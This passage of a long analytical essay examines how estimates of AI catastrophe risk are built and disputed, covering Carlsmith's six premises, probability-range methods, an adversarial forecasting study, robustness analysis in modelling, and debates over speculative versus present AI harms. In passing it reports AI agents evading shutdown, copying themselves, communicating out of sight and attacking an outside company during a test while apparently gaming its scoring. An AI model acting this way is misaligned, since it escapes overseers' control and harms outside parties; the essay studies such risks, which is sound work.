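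Some of the disagreement about individual premises arises because reviewers divide the risk differently between them. The first anonymous reviewer thought warning shots would probably prevent a trillion dollars of damage, and so gave that damage a 10% chance, but thought disempowerment 90% likely if the damage occurred. Aschenbrenner gave the same two premises 65% and 20%. Multiplying each reviewer's figures gives similar results, 9% and 13%, although the figures for each premise differ widely. Both reviewers expect people to correct AI systems in time to prevent disempowerment, but Aschenbrenner expects more of the correction to come after the damage.

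If we merge those two premises, the middle five reviewers range from 13% to 40%, a ratio of 3.1, which is larger than for any of the original six premises. The superforecasters who judged the same premises in 2023 also differed from Carlsmith most over disempowerment, giving it 5% against his 40%. Informed people seem to disagree more about whether people would stop misaligned AI before it was too late than about whether anyone will build it.

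### Premises as ranges

Someone who gives a premise a 40% chance may also be unsure about the 40%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest, the health economist Bates argued that people who ignore this uncertainty overestimate the risk. Bates borrowed a method other researchers had used to explain why we see no aliens.

Bates asked 42 readers of three online communities that discuss AI risk to estimate the probabilities of steps close to Carlsmith's, assuming someone invents AGI. Multiplying the group's average answers for each step gave 18.7%. A computer then picked a random respondent's answer separately for each step, multiplied those answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and their central value was 1.6%.

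A smaller example shows why so many totals are low. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But the risk is high only if all three probabilities are 90%, which happens one time in eight and gives a risk of 73%. The other seven times, at least one probability is 10%, and the risk is about 8% or less. One low probability is enough to make the product low, and the others can't offset it because no probability can exceed 100%.

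In this example, though, uncertainty about the probabilities changes the spread of possible risks but leaves the average at 12.5%. Critics pointed out that Bates got 1.6% by using a geometric mean of odds, which gives extremely low totals a lot of influence. The same results gave a 7.6% chance that the risk was above 35%, which alone makes the overall probability of catastrophe at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 totals was 9.7%, the same as the product of the ordinary averages for the steps, so random sampling did not lower the expected risk.

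Bates replied that any single figure is misleading and that the spread was the main point. If you learn that your house has either a 50% or a 1% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it, you shouldn't behave as if the chance were somewhere in between. The uncertainty is a good reason to find out who the electrician was, but it doesn't make a fire less likely.

Another objection is that the method mixes different people's answers. Kokotajlo gave a higher probability than Garfinkel to all six of Carlsmith's premises, presumably because they have different views of AI in general. If we think each is equally likely to be right, we should average their overall probabilities, which gives 22%. If we instead pick each premise's probability at random from one or the other, the average falls to 7.7%. Most of the resulting combinations take some answers from Kokotajlo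 and the rest from Garfinkel, and so represent a view that neither of them holds. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the average rose from 9.7% to 17.3%.

The central figure was also sensitive to a few unusual answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step raised it from 1.6% to about 7%.

In the survey, respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that people would fail to contain a misaligned AI at about three in four, while the others put it at about even. This difference accounted for nearly all of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates. The containment step corresponds to Carlsmith's fifth premise, the one that divided his reviewers most.

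*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes another way to express doubt about a premise. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you know nothing about. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET calls these figures belief and plausibility, and argues that decision-makers should see both because most of our uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than randomness. Grossi also separates risk from uncertainty in his criticism of the four-safeguard model.

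Reporting a range avoids false precision, but the range widens quickly as an argument adds premises. If all we know about each of six premises is that its conditional probability is between 40% and 90%, the probability of the conclusion could be anywhere from 0.4% to 53%. Most rival threats would have ranges that overlap with that.

### A race instead of a chain

Disagreement can also come from a premise built into a model's structure. A later essay by the same author as *'Dissolving' AI Risk* observes that Carlsmith's argument leaves out timing. The argument covers whether misaligned AI will reach the end of a series of steps, but not whether something else will get there first.

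The essay modeled the steps as a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic. On the survey's median dates, the catastrophe would come between 2054 and 2057, before the solution in 2060. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. Drawing the dates at random from everyone's answers lowered the risk from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. Assuming AI is invented in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved that risk.

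The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is probably too large. Respondents who estimated the chance of a catastrophe may already have allowed for someone solving alignment in time, in which case the model counts that possibility twice. The model also treats the solution as a single event that removes all the danger. Part of the fall is risk that shifted to other disasters that happened first. But the essay identifies a question that Carlsmith's six percentages leave out, and two people who agreed on all six could still disagree about it.

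### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people would agree about AI risk if they understood one another better, which estimates on a form can't show. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned, all of them specialists. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

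The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. During that time, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

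The result fits the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where four months of discussion hardly moved either specialists or superforecasters, although they had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the explanation, since both groups in the 2023 project could summarise each other's arguments well. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

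Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, preferably by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

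Resolving a crux tends to narrow a disagreement less than people hope, and one reason is mathematical. If someone expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it already. So learning the answer to a crux can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The pessimist thinks a test has an 80% chance of finding dangerous abilities, and would move to 24% if it did and 4% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks the test has a 10% chance of finding them, and would move to 5.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. Their 19-point gap would shrink to 18.5 points if the test found them and to 3.5 if it didn't. If we put the chance of finding them at 45%, midway between the two forecasts, the average gap after the test is about 10 points. The participants found no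 question that would narrow the gap nearly as much.

The sceptics said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them much but real demonstrations would. METR's 2026 findings on rogue deployments and the attack on Hugging Face are the kind of evidence they asked for. But the agents METR assessed couldn't yet make their deployments robust, so a sceptic could reasonably wait for stronger evidence.

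Most of the disagreement was about longer-term questions. The sceptics and the concerned group differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant way, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. An argument that goes straight from "powerful AI arrives" to "AI can overpower humanity" therefore leaves out a premise the groups disputed.

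When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a very large fall in population or well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The earlier figures also differed from Carlsmith's partly because of the definition of catastrophe. It required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost power to AI.

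The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached a new continent. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. That difference is not a disagreement about any single premise, and it affects every threat model that relies on such an argument.

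The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how common these views are. The search for cruxes also covered only existential catastrophe. In the Institute's later work on AI's contribution to biological and cyber risks, superforecasters and specialists have tended to give fairly similar forecasts.

### Where podcast guests contradict one another

Koçak and colleagues studied disagreement by analysing podcast guests' arguments rather than asking for probabilities. They sorted the premises behind the guests' opinions into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different guest, making 9,182 pairs. They used language models to classify whether the conclusions in each pair were compatible and to look for the premises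 that clashed. The models classified 82% of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, but four of these followed from a single root disagreement about whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two root disagreements were about whether a large number of good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures against new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both agreed that human extinction would be unacceptable.

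Causal claims made up 29% of the premises in the arguments about existential risk but 40% of the root disagreements. Facts about the present made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Value judgements accounted for 11% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up a larger share of the root disagreements about jobs than of those about existential risk, at nearly half. Guests who argued about AI companions often disagreed about what a good human relationship is.

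Across all topics, speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with 9% of their facts and 5% of their forecasts. Counting only the stated premises would therefore miss many of the causal claims, which are also a common source of disagreement. A speaker could also make an argument look longer by adding facts that nobody denies, or shorter by leaving out the step that an opponent would reject.

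Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted. Deciding which disagreements are roots takes more judgement, because the models have to predict whether one dispute would remain if the speakers settled another. The guests might also have answered each other's objections if they had met.

The percentages also give every disagreement equal weight. A dispute that separates estimates of 1% and 50% counts the same as one that separates estimates of 49% and 50%. Causal claims could therefore make up 40% of the root disagreements but account for much more or much less than 40% of the gap between optimists and pessimists.

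## Does a conclusion that survives changes of assumption deserve more trust?

People can check whether a conclusion depends on a disputed premise without settling the dispute. If AI is dangerous whether it advances quickly or slowly, people who disagree about its speed can still agree that it is dangerous. Philosophers of science call this kind of check robustness analysis, which means varying a model's assumptions to see whether its conclusion still holds.

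Levins (1966) gave the method's best-known defence in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. He pointed out that a faithful model of living populations might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists therefore use simpler models with assumptions they know are false, and they can't always tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently, and trusting the results they have in common.

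### Pesticides and predators

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains the method with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

The prey multiply at rate r, and the predators die at rate m. The number a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how many new predators each catch produces. Averaged over time, the number of predators for each prey animal is rb/m.

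A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it lowers this ratio. If r is 1, b is 0.1 and m is 0.5, there are five prey for every predator. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, there are almost nine. Spraying can therefore leave a farmer with relatively more pests and fewer of the animals that eat them. The same reasoning explains why predatory fish became more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when people fished less.

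This model assumes that the prey never run short of food. Adding a limit K to the prey population changes the ratio to r(b/m − 1/(aK)), but the pesticide still lowers it. The result also holds if each predator can eat only a limited amount. The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but this prediction fails once the prey population has a limit. A biologist therefore has better reason to trust the result about pesticides than the one about cycles.

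### What if every model shares the mistake?

In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves very little. If we know at least one of the models is true, a result they all imply must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true. In that case, agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world".

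In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that a model has a core, which scientists believe or want to test, and a variable part, which they add for convenience, so it isn't simply true or false. If the core produces the result with every admissible variable part, then the result follows from the core alone. Scientists still need observations to decide whether the core is true.

Weisberg similarly treats a robust result as a conditional statement that, other things being equal, if a system has the core structure, it will behave in a certain way. Robustness analysis finds such statements, but it doesn't show that a particular lake or field has the structure, or that nothing else will override the structure's effect.

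*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) examines Paul Krugman's model of why industry gathers in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of goods melts in transit, like an iceberg. Other economists later replaced this with a more ordinary transport cost and also changed his assumption about consumers' preferences. Industry still gathered in one place when transport was cheap, so the result doesn't depend on the iceberg assumption. But industry stayed spread out when economists added a cause that the original model had left out, a high cost for transporting farm goods.

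Kuorikoski and colleagues admit that robustness would be worthless if the core had no truth in it, which concedes much of the original objection. Varying a premise can show that the conclusion doesn't depend on it, but it doesn't support the premises that stay the same.

This is a serious limit for AI because the five threat models compared earlier all require safeguards or attempts at correction to fail, even though they differ over what AI must be able to do, who directs it and how the harm occurs. Someone may find all five convincing only because they have a low opinion of institutions. The agreement between the models can't show whether that opinion is right, because all five assume the same kind of failure.

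### What independence would have to mean

Agreement is much stronger evidence when the sources of support have different weaknesses. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) opens with a passage in which the philosopher Charles Peirce says reasoning should resemble a cable rather than a chain, because a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, while a cable can be strong even if each fibre is slender. Kuorikoski and colleagues explain that Wimsatt thinks fallible people should avoid long chains of inference and look for several independent ways to reach the same result.

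Independence here has an exact meaning. Let R mean that the result is true, and let D₁ and D₂ mean that a first and a second method support it. Then the methods are independent if:

P(D₂|D₁ and R) = P(D₂|R)

The same must hold when R is false. Once we know whether R is true, learning that one method supported it doesn't change how likely the other is to support it.

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. Each of three methods supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Support from one method raises the probability to 73%, and support from all three raises it to 95% if they are independent. If the second and third methods always give the same result as the first, the probability stays at 73%.

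Models can share a bias that is hard to notice. Many models of evolution seemed to support the conclusion that natural selection between groups has no effect, but Wimsatt argued that they had all inherited the same bias towards explaining wholes by their parts. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore propose a modest test for models, which is that there should be no positive reason to expect an error caused by one simplification to be caused by another too.

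Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models can't meet the formal independence condition this defence relies on. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show that a woman weighs 300 pounds, the best explanation is that she does, because her weight causes the readings. Nothing comparable connects a fact about the world to what a set of equations implies. Also, learning that the models' shared core gives a result with one simplification makes it more likely that the core will give the same result with another, which independence rules out.

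*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts her criticism of the condition but maintains that each successful variation still raises confidence a little, though high confidence would require showing that every false assumption is independent. Lehtinen, one of the three economists' defenders, also distinguishes between raising confidence and making it high in a later paper, *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. There he also answers McLoone, Orzack and Sober, who objected in 2025 that a model's implications are a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from deriving them. Lehtinen replies that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners, and may suspect that a result depends on a simplification and then discover that it doesn't.

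Arguments about AI catastrophe are further from the ideal than these models. Most are verbal, so nobody can check by calculation whether the conclusion still follows after a premise changes. Many of the people who make them have also read the same books and talked to one another. A new argument from this group may add a good deal of support, but less than the same argument would from someone who had never heard the others.

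### Arguments without a fast takeoff

The most important premise that people have dropped from the case for concern about AI is a fast takeoff, a sudden rise from modest ability to abilities far beyond ours. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces the change from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's argument focused on the difficulty of aligning AI and assumed that AI's abilities would probably jump.

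The jump supported the claims that a single AI system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and that people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error. Adamczewski describes how the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace then dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the focus on alignment, arguing that misaligned AI could take control of the future even if progress was gradual. Others turned to dangers that don't involve misalignment, such as misuse or a greater risk of war between major powers.

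Only the first of these changes closely resembles Levins's method. Christiano and Grace kept a core premise, varied another, and reached a similar conclusion. Those who turned to misuse and war changed both the premises and the danger, and kept only the advice to take AI seriously. So many different dangers would justify that advice that it can survive almost any change of premises.

A conclusion may also survive because people had already made up their minds and looked for new reasons when the old ones weakened. One sign of this would be people staying just as confident in the conclusion after losing a premise that had given it much of its support. In an interview summarised in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments plausible but fragile, and hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them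 out at length. Carlsmith's 2021 report did much to fill that gap. None of his six premises requires a fast takeoff, and he arrived at a much lower probability than Bostrom's argument suggested.

A premise can also return unnoticed. One reader of Adamczewski's history observed that worries about an AI arms race, which seemed to belong to the newer arguments, still depend on people expecting AI's abilities to grow suddenly. Without sudden growth, being first would give a country much less of an advantage.

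A premise can make a large difference to the risk even when the argument for concern doesn't need it. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 30% chance, and disaster has a 50% chance if takeoff is fast and a 10% chance if it is gradual. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. The argument for concern doesn't need a fast takeoff, since a 10% risk is still alarming, but proof that takeoff would be gradual would cut the risk by more than half.

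### The least we need to believe

Alex Flint went further in 2021 with *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, which uses no premise about agency, goals or the speed of takeoff. His argument has four steps: AI deserves attention, it is a cause for concern, people aren't already handling it adequately, and something can be done.

The first step starts from the fact that every powerful system today uses people as parts. Without judges and clerks, a court couldn't deliver a summons. AI may soon allow systems that shape the future without human parts. Flint thinks a change of this size deserves attention whatever the systems turn out to be like.

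To get from attention to concern, he argues that people are good at improving things they can tinker with. They have steadily improved aeroplanes and phones, but haven't been able to do the same with human minds. Once a powerful system has no human parts, people can improve all of it, so whoever controls it will grow more powerful over years or decades. Whether they later lose that power to AI or keep it forever, human power will grow quickly for a time, and such growth has raised existential risk in the past. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and influence.

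For the third step, Flint observed that companies were introducing AI about as fast as ordinary economic incentives would lead them to. If humanity had carefully chosen the safest pace, it would be a strange coincidence for that pace to also be the most profitable. For the fourth step, the claim that nothing can be done is very strong, because it means that every possible action would fail.

Flint's premises are weak enough for people with very different views of AI to accept most of them. But the conclusion is weak too, since a cause for concern might mean a risk of 20% or of 0.1%. The fourth step is even weaker, because it shows only that some action would probably help, and that action might help very little or not be worth taking.

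Much of the remaining argument depends on the premise about history. Flint leaves AI out of the historical record to avoid circular reasoning, and he is surely right that humans can destroy themselves more easily now than they could ten thousand years ago. But most of that increase comes from a few inventions of the past century, above all nuclear weapons. Sanitation and vaccines also gave people more power, and they probably made humanity safer. Flint accepts that some rapid gains in power have reduced existential risk, so he still has to show whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or vaccines. That requires the detailed premises about AI that he set out to avoid.

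An argument with so few premises also gives little guidance about what to do. *ASI existential risk*, a talk about artificial superintelligence, similarly attributes the danger to the power that AI gives people rather than to AI that escapes their control. It warns that much alignment research may speed up dangerous abilities, whereas someone who fears misaligned AI would usually want more of that research. Flint's conclusion is compatible with both views, so people who agree on it could still support opposite policies.

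The more doubtful a premise is, the more Flint gains by dropping it. In 2021, many people doubted that companies would build AI agents that plan and act for themselves. Companies now use such agents in their own work, so Flint gains very little by avoiding that premise, but still gains a lot by avoiding any premise about what the agents will want.

### Amodei's weaker version

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also tries to replace a strong argument with a weaker one. He criticises the claim that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. According to this argument, which applies instrumental convergence to training, power helps with so many training tasks that AI learns to seek it in general and eventually takes it from humans.

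Amodei thinks this is a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for a proof, and that it hides many assumptions. The most important, he thinks, is that an AI will pursue a single, narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models are psychologically much more complicated. They learn many humanlike motives and characters from the text they train on, and later training selects among these or adjusts them.

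Amodei replaces the claim with a more modest one, that AI models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons, and some of it will be coherent, persistent and destructive. As models become more capable, this behaviour could go from harming a few people to threatening everyone. A model might, for instance, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction or take a moral idea to a monstrous extreme. Amodei doesn't need to say which of these will happen, or that any of them certainly will.

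His premise is logically weaker than the one he criticises, so it is at least as probable. It is also easier to reconcile with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents persistently did harm although their goal seemed to be little more than working out how the test scored them.

But Amodei's version has hidden assumptions too. Most strange behaviour is harmless or easy to stop, so the argument needs some of it to be both destructive and impossible to correct. This is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, which divided his reviewers more than any other. The criticism also doesn't apply to some pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to end up with weird preferences that nobody chose, which doesn't require a single narrow goal. They disagree with Amodei more about whether developers can find and correct such preferences in time.

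### When the argument itself is wrong

A probability from an argument is only as good as the argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to allow for the chance that it is flawed. They were writing about very small risks, such as the fear that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

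P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a company argues that its new AI has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping during a test. Reviewers think there is a 99% chance that the argument is sound. If it isn't, they put the chance of escape at one in 1,000. The total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the company's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the company's calculation from one in a million to one in a billion would therefore barely change the total. It would nearly halve if a second team found and removed half the possible flaws in the argument.

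Even careful experts make mistakes of this kind. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb was more than twice as powerful as they had predicted, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument gives a 95% chance of catastrophe, but there is only a 30% chance that it is sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. The total is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 32%, which is about a third of the original figure but still far above zero. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument for doom has only shown that they should use P(X|not A), here 5%, but people often behave as if they had shown that AI is safe.

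Robustness also affects P(X|not A), the probability that the conclusion holds if the assumption is false. A conclusion with only one argument behind it may become much less probable when that argument fails, whereas a conclusion with several still has the others. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) counts at least six serious arguments, each of which someone could believe without believing the others. It also acknowledges that they overlap a good deal. A flaw in one could therefore be a reason to doubt several.

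The hardest part of using the formula is choosing P(X|not A), because we have to estimate the risk without our best argument about it. Accident records would supply the number for a car journey, but for a new kind of AI, two sensible people might choose 0.1% and 10%. Their totals could then differ a hundredfold even if they agreed about everything else. People can also count the same mistakes twice if their original estimate already allowed for them.

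### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction in *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker divides a decision into questions, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker judges the decision from several perspectives and gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

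Suppose a stranger offers you an investment with a 2% chance of a thousandfold return. On average it would return twenty times your money, so a sequence thinker might put in a large sum. A cluster thinker would also ask why the stranger needs your money, what experienced investors think, and how similar offers have turned out. If the stranger raised the promised return to a millionfold, the sequence thinker would be even more eager to invest, but the cluster thinker would not, because cluster thinking limits the influence of any perspective that is probably mistaken, however large a return it predicts.

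Sequence thinking about AI resembles multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises and acting on the result. A cluster thinker would treat that product as one perspective among several. Others might include the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters, the record of past predictions of technological disaster, and the behaviour of current AI systems. Flint's argument could be another, since it would still hold despite many of the mistakes that would invalidate Carlsmith's.

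Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, but he values sequence thinking for exploring and explaining ideas. Critics can see exactly where to object to a chain of premises. The weights in cluster thinking are often unwritten judgements, so it can be hard to find out why two cluster thinkers disagree. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project on AI risk disagreed in something like this way, which may be partly why discussing particular premises hardly changed their views.

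Cluster thinking also depends on the perspectives having different weaknesses. For example, a town below a dam may never have flooded. The residents' memories, the house prices and the insurance premiums all suggest that the town is safe, but they are all based on the same years without a flood. If an engineer calculates that a new crack will soon make the dam fail, her one chain of reasoning could deserve more weight than the other three perspectives combined.

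## Do risks with few assumptions get too little attention or too much?

The risks of fraudsters using chatbots to cheat pensioners, of biased hiring software and of a few companies growing too powerful depend on fewer disputed premises than the risk of an AI takeover. A person can worry about them without a theory of what future AI systems will want. Some critics conclude that these risks deserve more attention than they get and that takeover has had too much. Others reply that demanding firm evidence steers attention towards whatever is easiest to observe.

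### The case that they get too little

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero but could find out through further research. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements were imprecise, and later measurements settled the question. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war over the next decade would mostly reflect uncertainty about future events, so more observation wouldn't help as much.

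Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations usually let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if this continues, the most important risks, such as mass surveillance, job losses and a weaker free press, will come from people using AI for their own ends. The Industrial Revolution caused similar upheaval, so these risks don't require a new kind of agent.

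The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this picture, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had trusted them with a power grid. But OpenAI noticed the problem much more slowly than the robot's owners would need to notice one.

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the probability estimates people use to argue for putting takeover first. They argue that forecasters of extinction can only rely on personal judgement, because there are no similar past cases to count and no good theory to calculate from. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom because of controversial beliefs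 that reasonable people can reject, but they don't object to such forecasts as research.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate of doom can signal commitment to the safety community. Suppose 1,000 people study a long argument for doom, 50 find it convincing, and only those 50 take jobs in the field. A survey of the field will then show that everyone in it accepts the argument, although 95% of the people who studied it weren't convinced.

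Selection can also produce estimates that are too low. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about the near future, where people often do well by expecting little to change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate AI risk, but they set this aside because people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and should have to justify them. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to ban something, but it doesn't help us estimate the risk or decide whether to study it.

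A good track record doesn't settle whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters who both know the correct probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to identify the better one reliably with a common scoring method. However, they assume that events of every probability are equally common, so only one question in a hundred reveals the difference. A test of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none happened would be only 5%. Such a test could therefore identify someone who exaggerates small risks in general, though it wouldn't prove that they exaggerate the risk from AI.

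Takeover may also get attention because it makes a good story, and people tend to find detailed stories more probable than they should. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the vivid scenarios in popular books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

### The case that they get too much

Ben Garfinkel, who gave one of the lower estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers, compared the evidence about climate change and AI in a post on the EA Forum. Climate researchers have models they have reason to trust and records of what happened when temperatures changed in the past. When Garfinkel wrote, people studying misaligned AI relied on loose analogies, abstract arguments, the single example of human evolution, and AI systems that played video games. The evidence has since improved, and now includes the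 Hugging Face attack, but there is still nothing comparable to the climate record.

Garfinkel suggests that many possible threats to humanity seem to carry about a 10% risk when we first hear of them, and that in about 90% of cases, greater clarity would make us less worried. If it lowered the estimate to 1% in those cases, it would have to raise the estimate to 91% in the other 10% for the average to stay at 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%).

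Suppose there are 20 such threats and we can analyse only half of them. On average, nine of those ten will fall to 1% and one will rise to 91%. The ten we can't analyse will stay at 10%, above almost all of the others. So people who study existential risk may worry about AI partly because it is hard to analyse.

Garfinkel doesn't think this makes them irrational. You can expect to become less worried as you learn more and still be right to worry now, because you can't yet rule out the alarming answer. But when evidence is thin, people's conclusions depend heavily on their starting estimates. Some seem to start near a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone and ask for evidence that it won't, while Garfinkel starts much lower and wants evidence that it will.

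People who let the available evidence guide their attention can neglect present harms too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which don't cover every kind of harm equally. A driverless car crash is far more likely to appear in the database than a gradual loss of trust between neighbours.

A threat may also need many assumptions only because it hasn't happened yet. In June 2026, a scenario in which AI agents attacked an outside company would have had to assume that agents meant to work in isolation could communicate, that they would cooperate, and that they could break in. A month later, all three were known to be true, so the number of assumptions in June was a poor guide to how close the attack was.

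*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes a similar point about COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people saw how fast the virus had spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others treated uncertainty as evidence of safety, and thought this prediction too speculative because nobody had yet proved that the virus would spread as well elsewhere.

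The AI Futures Project admits that it could have chosen a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. One correct warning doesn't show how often warnings are correct. But this argument doesn't depend on how often they are, because not knowing whether a risk is zero is different from knowing that it is zero.

The AI Futures Project also denies that there is a clear line between speculative risks and others. Forecasters on the website Metaculus disagree widely about the chance of nuclear war before 2050. A quarter put it at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The objection is a good one, since Carlsmith's argument contains two kinds of uncertainty. Research might settle whether capable AI systems with faulty objectives tend to seek power, but it can't settle whether governments will respond in time, because they haven't yet decided what to do.

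In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing all seven crew members. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage its seals, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

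Price answers the objection that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. He says the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities are guesses, so Price's reply will persuade only people who already give the estimates some weight. Price also notes that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they were warning about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that most worries researchers.

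### Less concern or more inquiry?

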